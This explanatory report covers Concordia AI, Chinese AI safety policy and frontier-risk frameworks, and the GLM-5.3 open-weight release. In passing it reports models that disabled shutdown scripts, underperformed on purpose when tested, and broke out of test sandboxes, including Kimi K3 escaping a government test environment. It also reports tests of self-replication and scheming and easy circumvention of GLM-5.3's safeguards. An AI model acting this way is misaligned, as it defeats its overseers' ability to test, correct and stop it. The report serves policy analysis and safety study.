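# Brian Tse and Concordia AI on AI safety in China and international cooperation

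## Who Brian Tse is and what Concordia AI does

Brian Tse (谢旻希) is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI (安远AI), a Beijing organisation. He argues that China's government and AI researchers take the severe risks of advanced AI seriously, and concludes from this that the United States and China can and should discuss the gravest of those risks.

The risks he means come from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. They include large cyberattacks, help for people who want to make biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. In American debates, people often object to proposals to regulate or slow such models by saying that the Chinese do not care about AI safety and will never slow down, so American restraint only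 hands them the lead. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tse in October 2025 for the podcast episode Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, had recently heard people at a conference in Berkeley make this argument, among them technical staff of leading AI companies. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, described the same view in a podcast interview, Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). If this view of China is wrong, the case for racing loses one of its main supports. It therefore matters how well Tse knows the Chinese AI scene and how freely he can report on it.

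### From banking to AI governance

Tse worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI. He studied at Harvard, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Hong Kong, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. Neither biography gives dates for the bank job or the degrees. In the 2025 interview, Tse begins his own account about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua and in deep-learning hardware. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, excited him, but he was more interested in who should govern such systems.

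He went to Britain to pursue that question and became a policy affiliate at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford. He studied how governments had handled earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, and presented his work at DeepMind in London. He then became a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil society groups together. Around 2019 he also consulted for OpenAI, which was releasing GPT-2, an early large language model, in stages because it feared misuse. Tse says he gave outside input on the model's social implications and release strategy. How much his input influenced OpenAI is not on record. He also wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles.

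Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research institute, on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He told Labenz that he founded Concordia "around that time" to connect the worlds he had been moving between. Neither Tse nor his published biographies give an exact year, but BAAI published the principles in May 2019, which suggests a founding date of about 2019 or 2020. GovAI's page still lists the organisation under an earlier name, Concordia Consulting. Tse has since co-edited a Chinese book on AI governance and joined the consultative network of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI.

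### Three lines of work

Tse divides Concordia's work into three parts. The first is standards and policy, in which its staff take part in the national committees that write AI standards and advise government bodies. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), one of Concordia's regular reports, mentions one such advisory post, deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that four central government departments oversee. The committee had by then published a set of tests for AI models. Most covered forbidden content and data protection, though two checked for signs of AI "consciousness", such as a model appealing for rights or showing hostility to humanity. The post lets Concordia present its views to the committee, but the committee has worked mainly on issues other than frontier risks.

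The second part of Concordia's work is helping AI developers write safety frameworks and put them into practice. Its best-known product is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Lab and published in 2025. A year earlier, Concordia had instead described this work as building up the technical field of AI safety in China. It had organised what it calls the country's first fellowship programme on AI safety and alignment, and co-hosted a full-day forum at BAAI's annual conference in June 2023.

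The third part of Concordia's work is international dialogue. According to an Oxford biography (AIGI, *Kwan Yee Ng*), Ng manages Concordia's engagement with the United Nations and the global AI summits, as well as its Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries. In October 2026 a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. The trip also included meetings with technology companies in New York and Washington and an invitation-only conference in Berkeley, according to a summary of a Politico report (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

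Labenz asked Tse for the nearest American equivalent to Concordia AI and suggested FAR.AI, a safety research group that also convenes international meetings. Tse largely agreed with the comparison, but thought Concordia's role in national policy and standard-setting might set it apart.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, Zhou, Ng and Tse use "AI safety" to mean protection against broad harm from AI systems, through accident or misuse, and "AI security" to mean protection of the systems themselves against attack and compromise. When the meaning in a Chinese text is unclear, they translate the term as "AI safety/security". The newsletter *ChinAI #343* does the same with the title of a 2025 government-affiliated report.

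In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Communist Party leadership sets out its economic and social programme, adopted the goal of an AI *anquan* "supervision and regulation system". *Anquan* can mean "safety", which would suggest a state body that examines powerful models for catastrophic dangers, or "security", which would suggest tighter policing of hacking and data leaks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, show that the official record does not settle which meaning was intended. The decision placed the goal beside pandemics and cybersecurity without specifying the AI risks involved. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a provincial official, writing in *People's Daily*, called for research on keeping general-purpose large models safe and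 controllable.

*Anquan* also covers "content security", the official term for keeping unwanted material out of public view. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations. Singer and colleagues find that these mainly target politically sensitive output, which makes them a form of content control (rules on what an AI system may say, including political limits). Counting Chinese documents about AI *anquan* without checking what each one covers will therefore overstate the evidence of concern about frontier risks.

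### The Chinese institutions around Concordia

The institutions that produce these documents have very different powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, can keep a product off the Chinese market. A company must pass a provincial review and then a national one to enter the CAC's registry of approved services. Labenz recounts in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese companies with models ready to launch had to wait roughly six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. But Chinese regulation applies to the service, not the underlying model. The CAC can press Chinese cloud providers to drop an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded abroad.

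TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the technical documents behind such reviews. It can define good practice but cannot punish companies that fall short, and its standards are binding only where a law or regulator requires them. Ng's *AI Policy in China* ranks Chinese policy by hardness, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The difference matters for Tse's argument because some of the most detailed official language on frontier risks is in a TC260 document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, analysed the framework's third version in September 2026. *AI Safety in China #21* reported that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks.

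Two other bodies have influence but no legal authority. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It publishes research, tests models and works closely with the AIIA, so it can persuade companies to sign voluntary commitments, but it cannot fine them or stop a release. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, builds its own models and studies their risks. It can commit itself to a safety framework, but other developers do not have to follow that framework.

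Both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its backers present this network of existing institutions as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. The founding members listed in *AI Safety in China #19* include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the state-backed laboratory BAAI and the government-affiliated think tank CAICT. Concordia is none of these types of institution. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who announced the launch, said that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government supports it.

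CnAISDA can speak for Chinese experts abroad and advise officials at home, but it cannot require developers to submit models for testing. When Singer and colleagues examined it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget; the British institute had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself does not. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", although many observers had expected the Third Plenum's "supervision system" to produce a Chinese institute with domestic duties. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development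 first at home.

### Funding, legal form and closeness to the state

Concordia calls itself a certified social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose. The Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* uses the looser label "startup". In a conflict-of-interest statement appended to their 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that Concordia is independent and that no government or political group funds it or is affiliated with it. They wrote that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, none of them connected with the report. The statement does not specify the companies, the sums, the certifying body, Concordia's registered legal form, or whether foundations or private donors contribute.

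It is unsurprising that Concordia AI earns income from fees, given conditions in China. The United States has a sector of donor-funded AI safety non-profits, but Labenz found nothing like it in China, where universities do most of the comparable work. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) relays the essayist Nick Corvino's view that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money", though it adds that no available figures measure what they receive. Chinese law also requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. Selling advice lets Concordia AI avoid depending on scarce donations, but it also means that Concordia AI, which assesses the safety of Chinese models, may have Chinese AI companies among its clients. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does without the clients' names.

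Concordia's closeness to government is harder to measure than its funding. Its standards work and ties to state-backed laboratories let it follow drafts and arguments that foreigners seldom see, and show foreign research to the people who write Chinese standards. Zhou, Ng and Tse openly claim this advantage and, in the same statement, list it as a possible conflict of interest. Others treat it as a weakness. One group raising money on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, contrasts itself with Concordia and says that its base in Singapore gives it independence from both American and Chinese government controls. The group has an interest in saying so, and it bases its argument on location without citing any instance of interference.

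Concordia's publications are more candid than that contrast suggests. In 2024 it reported that Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek had described safety measures for their new models but appeared to have done little about frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, which does not help Tse's case. Concordia's public monitoring site rates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as safer than Chinese ones. Labenz noted that Concordia publishes these ratings from China, in both Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty.

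These are criticisms of companies and reports of official priorities. Concordia would probably lose its seats if it argued publicly against the Party's political limits on AI output. Military AI is probably a sensitive subject too. The 2024 report says it left out autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks.

The debate over a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI shows how little room Concordia can have to act. In September 2026, after several leaders of American AI companies had called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Weeks later Tse and Ng were in the United States, where they say they discussed the possibility of coordinating one, among other subjects. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the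 same. Concordia can tell them what Chinese researchers and companies think about that, but it has no authority to answer for Beijing, and campaigning for a slowdown in China would contradict the foreign ministry.

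## Does China take AI safety seriously? Tse's evidence and his critics

Concordia documents what Chinese officials, researchers and companies do about AI risks, though it cannot speak for the Chinese government. It does this mainly in *State of AI Safety in China*, a long report with editions in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. Between editions, Concordia covers new policies, papers and company announcements in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and comments on their implications. It published the 31st regular issue on 29 October 2026.

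The reports cover domestic policy, diplomacy, technical research, expert opinion and company practice. The first had about 160 pages, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tse gave copies to other participants in Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn. The May 2024 edition was a deck of 107 slides, and the 2026 edition has an interactive website. In 2026 Concordia found that official concern had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, according to a September column in Jewish World Review.

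### How Concordia counts safety research

For the 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia's staff collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. They kept only those about large models or AI models for scientific research, which clearly bounded the set but left out relevant safety work on smaller models. To find the leading research groups, they looked at the last two or three names on each paper, since these authors usually direct the work. A group counted as "key" if one of its researchers appeared in one of those positions on at least three papers.

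| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 on average | 13 (October 2023 edition) |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 on average | 11 (May 2024 edition) |
| June 2025 | about 36 | about 31 (2025 edition) |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 (July 2026 edition) |

The number of groups is a poor guide to growth because it depends on how strict Concordia's criteria are. The count fell from 13 to 11 between the first two editions because Concordia made the criteria much stricter. It dropped five groups, merged two and added four. Even with the stricter criteria, Concordia saw more Chinese groups taking an interest in the subject.

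The monthly figures are more useful. EconoTimes gives the last two from the 2026 edition, which show a 58% rise that the Jewish World Review column rounds to 60%. Each figure covers a single month, and conference deadlines make some months busier than others. The longer trend is harder to attribute to chance. If Concordia kept its selection rules roughly constant, monthly output grew more than ninefold in under three years.

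A count like this can show that more Chinese researchers work on frontier safety, or at least that the subject has become good to publish on. It cannot show whether safety takes a growing share of Chinese AI research, which would require counting all the other papers. It also cannot show whether companies use the results, and 20 of the 28 key groups in 2026 were at universities.

Concordia's category of frontier safety also covers more than the severe risks Tse writes about. The 2024 edition includes research on watermarking and deepfake detection, and a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark that tests models partly for Chinese values such as harmony. But it also includes work close to the centre of the Western debate, such as a Tianjin University benchmark that tests models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness".

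### Tse's case

Tse's best-known use of this material is his TIME article of 13 August 2025, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025). He argued that Chinese leaders regard safety as a precondition for fast development, and cited Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for technology, who had told the Davos forum that nobody can accelerate with confidence without working brakes. Tse gave a fuller version of the argument in his Cognitive Revolution interview two months later.

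Tse begins with China's top leadership. The Third Plenum of July 2024 called for oversight of AI *anquan*, which Tse reads as making AI safety a major public safety concern. In February 2025 the government added AI to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside cyberattacks, pandemics and natural disasters. Tse takes this as a sign that officials see AI as more than a content-control problem. In April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, and warned of "unprecedented" risks. The official summary described stages of risk management, from technical monitoring to early warning to emergency response. Tse found it much more detailed on safety than earlier statements at that level. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) that July, Zheng Nanning, an academic who had briefed the Politburo session, warned of loss of control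 over AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

Labenz objected that a White House meeting on AI can easily lead to nothing, and asked why a Politburo session should mean more. Tse replied that local officials study statements from such sessions to learn the leadership's priorities, and that companies and investors watch them too. Chinese plans also run for years, while an American executive order may not survive a change of president.

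This is a reasonable account of how Chinese policy spreads, but the interview also shows that AI safety policy still had far to spread. Tse's example of a priority that changed local behaviour was air pollution, for which the government had added environmental targets to local leaders' assessments. He mentioned no such target for AI safety. When Labenz asked what local officials were doing about AI safety, Tse described test zones for self-driving cars and a Shanghai consortium on labelling AI-generated content.

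Tse's strongest evidence is a binding rule that a company must test a chatbot against a national standard listing 31 risks before offering it to the Chinese public. The company must also give the CAC's provincial office accounts so that officials can try the model. If the officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and submits it again, sometimes over several rounds. By October 2025 companies had filed more than 500 systems and versions. Labenz considered the requirement stronger than anything in American law at the time, but roughly as strong as what the leading American companies did voluntarily.

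Tse also points out that China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. However, that total covers AI standards of every kind, and *AI Safety in China #21* noted that even the new AI security standards did not address frontier risks.

### The 3,500 products and the 31 risks

Tse says that regulators removed "over 3,500 non-compliant AI products" from the market. The number comes from a June 2025 CAC notice about a campaign against the misuse of AI. The campaign's first phase concentrated on face-swapping and voice-cloning that violated people's rights, and on unlabeled AI-generated material. These are real harms, and the figure is good evidence that the CAC enforces its rules against AI products, but it is not evidence that the CAC was acting against frontier risks.

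The other figure is the 31 risks in the chatbot standard. TC260's 2024 text, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, divides them into five groups:

- eight violations of "core socialist values", from inciting subversion of the state to spreading violence and pornography
- nine forms of discrimination
- five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property
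- seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unreliable answer in specialised services such as medicine

About a quarter of the list's 31 items are political and moral limits on content, and most of the rest also concern what a chatbot says. The list does not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

Tse largely accepts this. He told Labenz that Chinese developers use the same basic safety techniques as Western ones, such as filtering training data and monitoring for misuse, but appear to direct them mainly at the 31 risks. He said the burden of complying leaves companies less willing to do further safety work. He replies to the critics that the filing system is flexible. Chinese officials have repeatedly said it could evolve, and a regulator that already tests models before release could add tests for weapons knowledge or loss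 of control.

The point about capacity is fair, and many governments would find it harder to build such a system from scratch. But extra tests would still miss some models, because the rules cover services for the general public and exempt models that a company uses only for its own research or sells only to other businesses. A developer could therefore run a highly capable model internally without filing it, and loss of control could begin there as easily as in a public chatbot.

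### Political limits inside safety policy

Some critics accept that Chinese officials worry about severe risks but object to what else those officials count as AI safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It also argues that key parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". On this view, refusing to discuss a banned historical event makes a model safer by the official Chinese standard, even though it makes the model worse for users.

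Official documents support this. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Party's focus on information content as "unwavering", but also reports growing official concern about loss of control. In a September 2026 warning, which Cowhig (2026) summarised on a translation blog, the Ministry of State Security said that cheap, human-sounding AI text could threaten the Party's leadership and China's "ideological security". The ministry also said that people could use AI to create weapons.

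Tse answers that AI safety covers many risks, that countries will rank them differently, and that nobody should judge a country on a single measure. This counters the claim that China only controls content, but it does not address the China Media Project's objection about using one test to measure both political obedience and safety. Foreign governments can discuss biological misuse with China without accepting its political limits, but they cannot treat a pass in the Chinese filing system as proof that a model is safe by their own definition.

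### How the official view of loss of control has changed

CAICT, the think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, poses a different problem for Tse. In its November 2025 report, it accepted that highly advanced AI could escape control but thought this unlikely in the near term, so its ranking reflects a judgement about timing. CAICT also took at least one other frontier risk seriously enough to measure it. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

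Successive versions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework show how the official position has developed. The committee has issued one every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the early changes. In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

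TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some models have already altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others have deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broken out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 writes in the preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help make themselves more capable, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction move beyond human control. It also calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic AI risks.

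Critics can also cite the framework. TC260 names promoting AI innovation as its first priority, lists "illegal information" among the faults a model may produce, and classes foreign export controls as a supply-chain safety risk. Anyone who cites the document as evidence of concern about frontier risks has to separate the passages on those risks from the ones on content control and trade policy.

Other Chinese statements from 2026 raise the same concern as the new passages on loss of control. At WAIC in July, Xi said that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, collects this and similar remarks in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026) reported that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC cybersecurity official, set out five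 areas of AI risk at a press conference on 1 September. Nine days later, Concordia AI led its newsletter with the news that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

These statements do not refute CAICT's estimate of the likelihood, but they are more recent and carry more political weight than a think tank's ranking. The motives behind them are mixed. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure. A government can be very worried about the threat from American models without requiring much of its own developers.

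### From official concern to rules and company practice

The evidence that Chinese officials are concerned about AI safety is now strong, and much stronger than when Tse wrote in TIME. China's leader, its main AI regulator and its cybersecurity standards committee have all named loss of control as a risk to prepare for.

Binding rules have moved more slowly. Concordia AI's review of 2024 found that the most notable domestic developments were in national guidance and voluntary standards, and later additions have mostly been similar. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the government followed its emergency plan with response guidelines that mention frontier risks only briefly, and a new clause on AI in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements. The national legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 included a general AI law, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory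 Trends in China's AI Governance* found that no official draft had appeared. Tse himself noted that the TC260 framework's 2025 advice to filter hazardous knowledge out of training data was not binding.

The rules for AI agents come closest to an exception. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and to let users keep the final decision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. TC260 has proposed eight further standards on agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says TC260's supporting report deals mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but also covers limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These measures could reduce the risk of losing control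 of an agent, even though officials wrote them with more ordinary failures in mind.

Tse's case is weakest on what Chinese developers do in practice. In October 2025 he acknowledged that the vast majority of Chinese companies had published no test results for loss of control or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of international safety pledges from 2024, had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek was also missing from a second round of domestic pledges.

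A year later, the research firm SemiAnalysis did a larger count, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The percentage probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, since such a long list must include many minor models, and companies may test without publishing. But outsiders cannot assess unpublished tests, and nine models with results at launch is very few for nine companies over almost six years.

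There are signs that Chinese AI companies are taking safety more seriously. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 and admitted that users could remove an open-weight model's protections by training it further. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported a staged release of GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and steps by Kimi's developer to curb the model's use in cyberattacks. Companies also have more reason to act because Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment that August. Thorbecke (2026) judged in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

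The clearest new evidence is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned and Concordia published in November 2026. Concordia designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and states that DeepSeek did not review or change the findings. The arrangement confirms that Concordia has at least one paying client among the developers whose safety it judges. It also shows a leading Chinese company choosing to go beyond the 31 risks, since Chinese standards allow developers to commission such assessments but do not require it. The "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from 13 August, in which case the public got the results about three months after the model.

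## Concordia's risk frameworks and model tests

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 gives developers a procedure for deciding what to do with the results of safety assessments they commission. Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab updated it to version 2.0 in July 2026. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues adapted the framework to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Five of the eight contributors work for Concordia and three for Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models.

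### Six stages and three zones

Both frameworks take a developer through the same six stages:

1. Identification: work out how the model could cause severe harm.
2. Thresholds: set the limits of acceptable risk.
3. Analysis: test the model against those limits before and during development, before release and afterwards.
4. Evaluation: place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Mitigation: add safeguards and test again until the remaining risk is acceptable.
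6. Governance: give committees and review boards responsibility for the process.

The thresholds are divided into red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes in cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, mass manipulation and loss of control, and yellow lines, which are early-warning signs that a model is approaching such an outcome. Basic testing is enough for a model below the yellow line, but above it the developer needs stricter safeguards and stronger evidence that they work. The idea of red and yellow lines comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper whose title refers to a graph on which safety and capability rise together.

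The zone then determines how the developer may release the model:

| Zone | Model on the developer's own service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine release with continuous monitoring | Full release, provided the risk stays acceptable even in versions that other people have modified |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled access | Staged or restricted release, for example to vetted researchers first |
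| Red | Suspend development, release or both until the risk falls | Suspend or postpone release; if the weights are already out, rely on defences elsewhere |

Shanghai AI Lab immediately tried the procedure on 18 models and reported the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), to which Concordia contributed. In one cyber test, a model had to break into servers and find hidden text. In the self-replication test, an AI agent had to copy its own weights, code and software environment to other machines without human supervision.

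No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. A few reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. The lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

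The absence of red-zone results is less reassuring given which models were tested. The sample included eight Chinese models, all from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but none of the lab's own. It also left out some of the strongest American models available at the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The lab warned that newer models' safety scores were gradually falling for cyberattacks, manipulation, and collusion between AI agents. A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, revisited five of the risk areas and tested ways to reduce the risks.

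### Why an open-weight model crosses a threshold sooner

A company that offers a model only through its own service can check who its customers are, screen their requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. Version 2.0 relies on such controls for models in the yellow zone. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses these controls and cannot take the weights back.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to set thresholds for this case by considering four things together. The deployment environment is where people use the model and under what oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm, such as a criminal group or a fault in the model. The enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. These three determine how much risk a release creates. The fourth, societal resilience, is how well a society can withstand and recover from the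 harm, for instance through good cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb.

Publishing a model's weights changes the environment, the threat sources and the capability that the developer has to assess. The environment becomes every computer on which someone runs the model, whatever rules apply there, if any. There are more threat sources because the developer can no longer choose who uses the model. Few people can modify a large model, but a professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The developer therefore has to judge capability by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, even if the model refuses dangerous requests at release.

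For these reasons, an open-weight model can cross a threshold with capabilities that would be acceptable on a company's own service. Open release can also strengthen resilience, since defenders can adapt the model to their own systems. Tse and colleagues accept that this could justify higher thresholds over time, but only if defences improve faster than attackers' capabilities.

The framework gives no formula for combining the four factors and calls for a "holistic judgment" instead. That is understandable, since nobody has a good unit for societal resilience, but it means two developers could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

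### From the yellow zone to a download: GLM-5.3

Suppose a company finds that its new model is good at discovering flaws in widely used software and can sometimes turn them into working attacks. The model has crossed the yellow line but not the red one. On its own service, the company limits the most dangerous functions to customers whose identity it has checked, watches for signs of attacks and blocks accounts that misuse the model. If tests show that these controls work, the company can launch.

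If the company also wants to publish the weights, identity checks and account bans no longer help. The published model keeps its safety training, but Tse and colleagues stress that current methods do not reliably survive further training by other people. The company therefore has to test modified versions of the model as well as its own. If a modified version crosses the red line, the company should not publish the weights. If it stays in the yellow zone, the company can first give the model to security teams, let them repair the flaws it finds, and then reconsider publishing once society may be better prepared for the same capability.

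Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the company's own figures, reproduced in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, up from 77.2 for the previous version, GLM-5.2. That was slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4, still behind both American models. Z.AI described the capability as "emergent" and said it had grown faster than expected. But the company had also trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so some improvement was to be expected.

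Z.AI announced the model on 14 August but withheld the weights until 28 August while selected security partners evaluated it. A Concordia researcher said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

Three months later, Tse and colleagues presented the release as an example of good practice. They wrote that Z.AI first gave access to vetted partners, then widened access through its service, and released the weights once safety evaluations were complete. But SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported on launch day that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could already use the model. The only source Tse and colleagues cite for the completed evaluations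 is Z.AI's announcement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out. The Z.AI co-authors may know first-hand that the company finished the evaluations, but the framework does not include the results or the zone the model was in.

Two weeks was also a short time for defenders. According to SiliconANGLE, Z.AI said GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 flaws in 269 software projects, about half of them of medium severity or worse. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before publishing it. Z.AI may have reported some of the flaws earlier, but the two-week delay alone was probably too short for many of the projects to fix theirs.

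A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.AI had released the model without meaningful safeguards. Simple techniques got past its protections in most of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. The researchers are not neutral, because they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and sells restricted access to comparable models. Even so, their result matches what Concordia's own framework would predict for safeguards on a downloadable model. The staged release gave some defenders a head start, but it did not make the published model much harder to misuse.

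### The dispute over open weights

GLM-5.3 intensified a long-running argument over access to models with strong cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, while Z.AI's restrictions lasted two weeks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills approach the state of the art. Baptista and Chen reported Z.AI's reply that a few companies with closed models should not control the best defensive tools, because small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need them too.

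The danger added by an open release depends partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk and recommend lighter checks for models much less capable than the best closed ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of a Claude model released four months earlier and judged its safeguards and security "mixed".

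A lag of a few months gives defenders some time to prepare, though less than before. The open model can still be harmful when it arrives, because it lacks the account checks and monitoring that came with the older closed model. Comparing capabilities alone therefore understates the risk an open release adds. Tse and colleagues also concede that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable.

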